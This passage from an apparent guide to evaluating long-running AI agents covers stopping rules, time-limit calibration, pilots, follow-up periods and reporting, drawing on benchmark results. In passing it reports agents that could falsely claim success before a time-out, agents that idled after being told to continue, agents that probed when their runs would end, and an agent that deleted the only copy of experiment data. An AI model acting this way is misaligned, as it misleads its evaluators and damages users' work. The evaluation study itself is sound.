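The easiest way to test a rule for stopping runs early is to use old runs that nobody stopped. The evaluator applies the rule to each record as if the run were still going, then counts how many of the runs that later succeeded would have been stopped. These must not be runs that were used to design the rule, because a rule nearly always looks good on the data it was based on.

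Old runs may not resemble those of a new agent, however, so the evaluator also has to test the rule in use. The way to do this is to let a random share of the flagged runs continue:

1. Before the batch starts, the evaluator writes down the rule and the share of flagged runs that will continue, such as one in four.
2. Each time the rule flags a run, the harness draws a random number to decide whether to stop it. The agent receives no message either way.
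3. The runs that continue go on to their own end or the normal limit, and the grader marks them without knowing that the rule flagged them.

Suppose the rule flags 200 runs. The harness stops 150 and lets 50 continue, and 10 of the 50 pass. False alarms make up about 20% of the flagged runs, give or take 11 percentage points, so stopping the other 150 lost roughly 30 passes. If each stopped run had four hours left, the rule saved 600 hours, or 20 hours for each lost pass. Agent B averages 6.8 hours per pass, so someone with enough other tasks could use that time to gain more passes than the rule lost. The test itself takes 200 hours, because the 50 continued runs use four hours each.

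If an operator chose by hand which runs to continue, they would probably pick the promising ones, and the rule would seem to make more mistakes than it does.

A small test can't prove that a stopping rule is safe. If 30 runs flagged for stopping are allowed to continue and none passes, the true pass rate could still be almost 10%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of flagged runs would have passed, an evaluator needs about 60 continued runs with no successes. Zhou and colleagues also advise testing stopping rules on matched tasks for both accuracy and token use.

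### Tasks where the agent should wait

Some tasks require an agent to wait a long time for an event it can't speed up, such as concert tickets going on sale. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 such tasks in ten imitation web services, including an email program and a stock-trading site. One task asks the agent to watch a jobs page and apply if a new role mentions a certain technology.

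The server plays back a script of events, such as new messages and changing prices, regardless of what the agent does. The awaited event comes at a random time between 10 seconds and 10 minutes after the start. In 38 tasks, the agent only has to notice the event and report it. In another 42, it must also take some action, such as opening messages to look for an attachment.

In the remaining 20 tasks, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when the simulation ends. Maldaner and colleagues added these tasks because an agent could otherwise cheat by claiming success just before time ran out. An evaluator who counted unfinished runs as failures would fail every correct run on these tasks.

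The researchers compared two ways of waiting. A "sleep" tool pauses the agent for a fixed number of seconds, after which it has to look at the page again. A "wait_for" tool takes a description of the event and a maximum waiting time. It compares the text of the page with an earlier copy once a second and calls the model only when something new appears. The researchers then slowed the simulation down to a quarter of its speed, so that the tasks could last 40 minutes. The results for GPT-5.4 were:

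| Maximum length | Tool | Tasks passed | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | wait_for | 75 | $0.23 |
| 10 minutes | sleep | 68 | $1.17 |
| 40 minutes | wait_for | 69 | $0.48 |
| 40 minutes | sleep | 56 | $4.65 |

When the tasks were made four times as long, waiting with "sleep" cost about four times as much, because the agent kept waking up to check, often after only 5 or 10 seconds. The most expensive task cost $31.15. When the "sleep" agent succeeded, it reacted slightly faster than the "wait_for" agent, with a median of 39 seconds compared with 55. In the longer version, most of its failures happened because it gave up before the event. Even in the short version, it sometimes reported that it had found nothing and ended the run, so it failed five more of the 20 tasks without an event than the "wait_for" agent did.

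The difference in cost is too large to be due to chance, but with 100 tasks, a gap of 13 passes is close to what chance alone could produce. The event times are artificial, and newer models than GPT-5.4 may be better at waiting. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues note in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents* that the tasks leave out opportunities that disappear again, such as a brief dip in a share price. An agent that reacts late can therefore still pass.

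Even so, the results are a reason not to treat inactivity as a sign of failure. In the short version, the "wait_for" agent did at least as well as the "sleep" agent, with a median of 6 tool calls per task compared with 19.5. If event times were spread evenly and a harness stopped every run that had no result after five minutes, it would end about half of the 10-minute tasks and almost nine tenths of the 40-minute tasks before the event occurred.

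The "wait_for" tool also records what the agent is waiting for and how long it intends to wait. A stopping rule could use that record to let the run continue until that time has passed. The rule would still miss an agent that is waiting for something that can't happen. For instance, the agent that put five events into the wrong calendar could wait indefinitely for replies to invitations that nobody had received.

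## How should the window be chosen and reported?

An evaluator who sets the limit after seeing the results can pick the winner. In the running example, agent A is 20 points ahead under a two-hour limit, and agent B is 20 points ahead under a twelve-hour limit. The evaluator should therefore settle the whole window before the main batch starts:

1. Decide what the score should measure, and on which clock.
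2. Run a pilot with much more time than the agents seem to need.
3. Draw the success-by-time curve for each agent.
4. Set the limit where a longer one would hardly change the score.
5. Fix the number and timing of interim looks.
6. Set the follow-up period from the time that faults took to surface in earlier work.

### The question and the clock

If the work has a real deadline, the evaluator can use it as the limit and doesn't need to look for a longer one. If the aim is to measure what an agent can do however long it takes, the limit should be long enough that almost no run reaches it.

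The choice of window can change which model ranks first. Cole and colleagues ran six models at eight time limits, from 1/128 of each task's full time to all of it. GPT-6 Astra did better at the shorter limits, while Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score at the full limit. In *Infrathon* (2026), where agents optimise the software infrastructure behind AI models, three tasks had a different leader halfway through the time budget than at the end, and two of them still did at the three-quarter mark.

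It also matters whether the window is measured in hours or tokens. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), a study of agents that do research automatically, sets budgets in input and output tokens instead of hours, partly because several agents working in parallel can use more computing in an hour than one agent can. Tokens are better for comparisons that other people will repeat on different servers, while hours are more useful to a reader who will be waiting for the work. The harness can record both with almost no extra work, so that readers can redraw the curve in either unit.

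### A pilot with ample room

The pilot needs a longer time limit than the final one is likely to be, because its runs can be rescored under a shorter limit but not a longer one. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks, between 10 and 1,000 times the usual budgets. They warn that a curve can level off because of a time-out or a cap on turns, even when more tokens could have helped the agent. A pilot should therefore relax every cap, not just the one the evaluator is studying. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt and reran any attempt in which a single call to the model hit a 90-minute time-out.

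To save money, the pilot can use a random sample of the tasks, but it should include every agent in the comparison, especially the slowest. If the pilot ran only agent A, a four-hour limit would seem long enough, because all of A's runs have ended by then. But that limit would include only 45 of agent B's 70 eventual successes, or 64%.

### Where to set the limit

Suppose the pilot gives both agents 12 hours for 100 runs each, and B's late passes are spread evenly between the fourth and twelfth hours:

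| Limit | A's passes | B's passes | B's passes lost to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50 | 45 | 25 |
| 6 hours | 50 | 51 | 19 |
| 8 hours | 50 | 58 | 12 |
| 10 hours | 50 | 64 | 6 |
| 12 hours | 50 | 70 | 0 |

A common rule is to accept a limit if a longer one would change the score by less than the margin of error. With 100 runs, the margin around B's 70% is about 9 points, so a ten-hour limit is acceptable and an eight-hour limit isn't. With 1,000 runs, the margin is about 3 points, and ten hours is too short. Taken literally, the rule lets an evaluator justify a shorter limit by running a smaller pilot.

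It is safer to fix a tolerance first, based on the smallest difference between agents that would matter. If that tolerance is two points, B needs a window of about 11 hours 20 minutes, so the evaluator may as well keep the 12 hours. The pilot also has to be large enough to detect late passes. If none of 100 runs passes in the last two hours, the true share of runs that pass that late could still be almost 3%.

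Some tasks have no such limit. In *Infrathon*, where agents can keep improving their work, the best score rose during the second half of the budget in 135 of 150 runs. Most of these gains were small, but 33 runs gained more than 10%. For such tasks, the evaluator has to base the limit on how people will use the agent, or report results at several limits.

The size of the extension also matters. On five of their tasks, Cole and colleagues found that going from half the limit to the full limit raised the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol by 10 points. On two of those tasks, a new run with one extra hour gained only half a point. Adding an hour to an eight-hour limit is only about a sixth of a doubling, so it is a weak test of whether the limit is long enough, and doubling the limit is a better one.

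### A flat stretch is not always the end

An evaluator who ends a small pilot when the curve stops rising may miss later passes. About a quarter of B's runs would pass after the fourth hour, but a pilot with only 20 of B's runs has a 27% chance of showing no passes between the fourth and sixth hours. With 100 runs, that chance falls to about 0.2%.

More runs won't show whether the curve has leveled off for good if the tasks themselves cause the flat stretch. If B's remaining tasks all require an eight-hour computation, the curve will be flat from the fourth hour to the eighth however many runs there are. The number of runs still going is a better sign of whether the curve could rise again. At six hours, about a third of B's runs have not ended, and any of them could still pass. The curve is certain to stay flat only once every run has ended.

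*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) contains a real example, from a task built around a dungeon game. Each figure is the best score so far, under a method in which the agent keeps revising its own solution:

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 11.3 | 15.2 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
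| GPT-5.4 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.9 |

At four hours, Opus 4.8 seemed to have stalled, but it more than doubled its score over the next six hours. GPT-5.4 made no progress for six hours and then improved slightly. Someone who stopped both at four hours would have ranked GPT-5.4 first. These results come from one task, with one series of scores per model, so they don't show how common late gains are.

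### Fixing the looks in advance

The evaluator next writes down when anyone will compare the agents' scores, which runs will count, and what result would end the test early. Someone still has to watch for crashed machines, but they can do that without seeing which agent is ahead.

Suppose the runs start evenly over 24 hours and the window is 12 hours. The evaluator plans an early look at hour 24, with a p-value threshold of 1%, and a final comparison at hour 36, with a threshold of 4%. The chance of at least one false alarm is at most 5%, the sum of the two thresholds. The early look follows the age rule and uses only runs that started at least 12 hours earlier.

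At hour 24, that leaves 50 runs per agent. If they are typical, A has 25 passes and B has 35, which gives a p-value of 0.04. This is above the 1% threshold, so the batch continues. At hour 36, A has 50 passes and B has 70, which gives a p-value of 0.004, and the evaluator can declare B better. All the runs had already started by the first look, so stopping then would have saved only the time needed to finish them. For a batch like this, it may be simpler to plan no early look.

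### Calibrating limits in practice

The best-documented calibration of an agent test is of its memory and processor limits. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of each task's specification to no limit.

Between the strictest and loosest settings, the success rate rose by 6 percentage points and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. Most of the fall in errors happened by three times the specification, but the score hardly changed over that range (*p* = 0.40). Most of the runs that crashed under the strict setting would have failed anyway. Above three times, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. The extra memory also let agents use new methods, such as installing large software packages.

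Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed allowance and a higher ceiling, close enough together that the difference in scores between them is within noise. It considers three times the specification a reasonable ceiling for Terminal-Bench 2.0. The experiment didn't detect an effect from the extra allowance (p = 0.40), but this doesn't rule one out. Scores across the moderate settings still varied by just under 2 points, and Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups match.

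The experiment did not vary time, but in August 2026 the maintainers of Terminal-Bench applied the same method to it. For version 4.0, they ran the tasks with ample time and then set a limit of eight hours for every task. Frontier models now rarely or never reach the limit, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. The release notes don't give the share of its runs that the limit stopped, so readers can't tell how much a longer limit might raise its score.

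Bauer, a reviewer for the benchmark, explains in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) that every task in the previous version had passed its individual checks. Only after that version was complete, when he and others looked at the results across the whole set, did they find that agents were failing some tasks because the time budget was too short.

Terminal-Bench 2.1, released in May, used a different rule. Eight tasks in version 2.0 had budgets too small for at least one valid approach to finish consistently (Terminal-Bench, 2026). *Benchmarks as Software* explains that the maintainers raised a limit that was too tight either to the factor closest to the original proposal or to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and its tests needed. This gives a correct solution some extra time on slow machines and keeps the task close to the difficulty its contributor intended. Buchanan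 and colleagues decided against tuning each limit separately because that would take many test runs and add another subjective choice.

The 1.5-times rule is easy to apply and audit, but it is based on how long the reference solution takes to run, which doesn't include the time needed to find that solution. If the reference solution compiles a program in ten minutes, the rule requires a limit of at least 15 minutes, and 15 minutes isn't enough to compile the program twice. Tests with longer limits showed that the benchmark's standard limits still affected comparisons after the repairs.

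The two methods work well together because the 1.5-times rule gives a minimum window, below which a task may be impossible, and a pilot shows how much more time agents need before the limit stops affecting the score.

### Objections to long limits

The most obvious objection is the cost. One attempt by GPT-6 Astra in the tests by Cole and colleagues cost $235 on average at list prices. Eight attempts at each of the 26 tasks therefore cost about $49,000 for one model. Long limits are also expensive when a model keeps working without success. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists these totals for a full evaluation:

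| Model | Tokens | Cost | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.0 billion | $4,700 | 64.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 billion | $600 | 58.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.6 billion | $9,600 | 12.4% |

Sonnet 5 used about 14 times as many tokens as GPT-6.1 Sol and solved about a fifth as many tasks. An eight-hour limit adds little cost when an agent finishes in one hour, so most of the cost comes from runs that don't finish. An evaluator can reduce that cost by stopping most of these runs early and letting a random sample continue. As another safeguard, McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt when a model classified at least three submissions in a row as equivalent.

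Terminal-Bench (2026) also offers challenges with no time or resource limits, in which agents build an entire codebase over several days at a cost of roughly $1,000 or more each. Without a limit, the evaluation relies on the agent to stop. In a programming run described in *Stateless Language Agents*, agents repeatedly declared their work optimal and then waited, even after being restarted and prompted to continue.

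Generous limits can also reward brute force. Anthropic describes a statistics task in which some models begin by installing many data-science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models do the mathematics with the standard library and need far less memory. Extra time could similarly favour an agent that tries every option over one that finds the answer quickly. Anthropic considers both kinds of ability worth testing, but readers can't tell which one a score reflects unless the resource settings are reported with it.

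For the same reason, a limit that suits a benchmark may not suit a user. A user who needs an answer within an hour learns little from a score measured at eight hours. The success-by-time curve largely solves this problem because users can look up the success rate at their own deadline. However, an agent might have worked differently if it had known about that deadline.

Finally, a limit tuned to today's models goes out of date. Newer models may finish sooner, or they may make better use of large budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues usually found. In the second case, a fixed budget will increasingly understate what new models can do. *Benchmarks as Software* therefore argues against calibrating limits to any particular set of agents and recommends testing how much the scores change with the budget.

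That sensitivity test also depends on the agents available at the time, so evaluators have to repeat it, using the share of stopped runs to decide when. If the tolerance is two points and the old limit stops 10% of a new model's runs, that limit may no longer be long enough for the model.

Changing the limit makes new scores no longer comparable with old ones. Terminal-Bench requires new runs after such a change, but only regrading after a change to the grader. Evaluators who kept the finishing times can partly restore the comparison by also reporting the new runs at the old limit.

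### Should the agent know the limit?

An agent can plan around a time limit only if it knows the limit and can track time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this in *AgentTime*, using 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. They removed the benchmarks' own limits and asked each agent to work on a task for the whole of a given period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent did every task three times, with a different period each time. They also set a hidden cutoff at twice the task's longest period.

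| Agent | Ended within 5% of the requested time | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how much time was requested. The request had much more effect on open-ended work, such as optimisation, where asking for 16 times as much time made runs about eight times as long. When the researchers swapped the harnesses on a smaller set of tasks, most of the difference between Astra and Fable remained, so it came mainly from the models.

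Agents were also poor at predicting how long their runs would take. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol, and most were too high. Even so, an evaluator who used the forecasts as limits would have stopped about a third of Fable's and Astra's runs before they ended.

An agent can keep to the requested time without using it well. Of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify from the transcripts, the agent slept after it appeared to have finished in 14 and ended by rechecking earlier work in 74. For nearly two thirds of tasks, the longest requested time gave the same score as the shortest. The score rose for about a quarter of tasks and fell for about one in eight, so some of the rises were probably due to chance. But on one desktop task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

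These results don't fully show how agents would treat a time limit, because telling an agent to work for a full hour differs from allowing it up to an hour. Requiring the full hour comes close to telling the agent to wait. Each agent also had only one run per task and period. The experiment cost about $93,000, so repeating every run would have been expensive.

Telling agents the time limit makes sense when the eventual user would also tell them. Terminal-Bench tasks have stated the limit since version 3.0. An agent told that it has 20 minutes left can save a working version instead of starting a risky change. The harness should also give agents a reliable clock. If only some agents are told the limit, a comparison between them partly measures the effect of that information.

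When the limit is only there to protect the evaluator's budget, there is more reason to leave it out of the instructions and set it well above what the pilot runs needed. The agent then works until it thinks it has finished, and its runs are easier to rescore at shorter limits. The agent may still try to find the limit. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation of agents that used an outside signal to probe when their runs would end. Those agents are believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs. If stating the limit might affect the ranking, the evaluator can run a sample of tasks with and without it in the instructions.

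### How long to follow up

The follow-up period should last until few faults are likely to remain hidden. The published error delays are only a rough starting point, because they cover errors that surfaced during a run, not in later use. An evaluator therefore has to follow some finished work for longer than usual and record when each fault appears.

Calendar time can be misleading because many faults appear only when somebody uses the affected part. If an agent writes a program for closing the accounts each month, three weeks without a reported error may mean only that nobody has run it. The follow-up should cover at least one full cycle of use, or the evaluator can run the month-end job on copied data the day after the agent finishes.

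In the running example, 20 of B's 70 passes contain a hidden fault, and 10 of these faults surface in the first week. Suppose half of the remaining faults surface in each later week. Then 5 surface in the second week and 2 or 3 in the third. If finding a fault before release saves $400 and a week's delay costs $1,500, the first week saves $4,000 and the second $2,000. The third would save about $1,000, which is less than the delay costs, so the evaluator should stop after two weeks.

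Rare but severe damage changes this calculation. Suppose one run in 500 also leaves a fault that would cost $1 million. Suppose too that half of these faults give a warning in the first week and half of the rest in each later week, always early enough to prevent the loss. For 100 runs, the first week of waiting prevents an expected loss of $100,000. Each further week of waiting is worth at least $1,500 through the seventh week.

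Even seven weeks without a severe fault would be weak evidence that the agent is safe. About 82% of batches like this one contain no severe fault, so the evaluator would usually see none however long they waited. Estimating a rare risk takes more runs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 causes severe damage, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs without any.

Waiting also doesn't help the evaluator find damage that has already happened. When an agent deleted the only copy of an experiment's data, comparing the files before and after would have shown the loss immediately. For severe risks, the evaluator should run the agent on a copy of the real system, compare everything it could have changed before and after the run, and read the full record of its actions. The evaluator can then use the follow-up period to look for faults that appear only in use.

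If readers can't wait for the follow-up to end, the evaluator can publish a provisional score with its date and correct it later.

### What to report

A leaderboard dispute in September 2025 shows why a score should be reported with its time limit. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes how the company OpenBlock Labs submitted an agent that seemed to have taken first place. The company had used a fixed limit of 30 minutes per task, while most tasks in that version of the benchmark had a limit of five minutes. Compared with the benchmark's limits, the agent had more time on 75 tasks, less on 3 and the same on 2. The maintainers believed it was an honest mistake and replaced the score with a footnote. OpenBlock Labs then reran the agent under the correct limits, and it came first again.

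The extra time hadn't decided first place, but nobody could know that until the company had repeated the test. A report on a long-running agent should therefore state the following, shown here with agent B's figures:

- **Limits and clock:** 12 hours of wall-clock time from the start of each run, with no cap on tokens or steps. The agent knew the limit and had a clock. Memory and processor allowances belong here too.
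- **Share of runs stopped:** none of 100. If there are several limits, each needs its own figure, as do runs lost to infrastructure faults.
- **Scoring rule:** a run that reaches the limit counts as a failure, even if it has saved some work.
- **Success-by-time curve:** 20% at two hours, 45% at four and 70% at twelve, with the number of runs still under observation at each point.
- **Looks taken:** one at hour 24 with a threshold of 1%, and the final comparison at hour 36 with a threshold of 4%, both planned before the batch started.
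- **Follow-up period:** two weeks of ordinary use after delivery, during which 15 of the 70 passes turned out to contain a fault.
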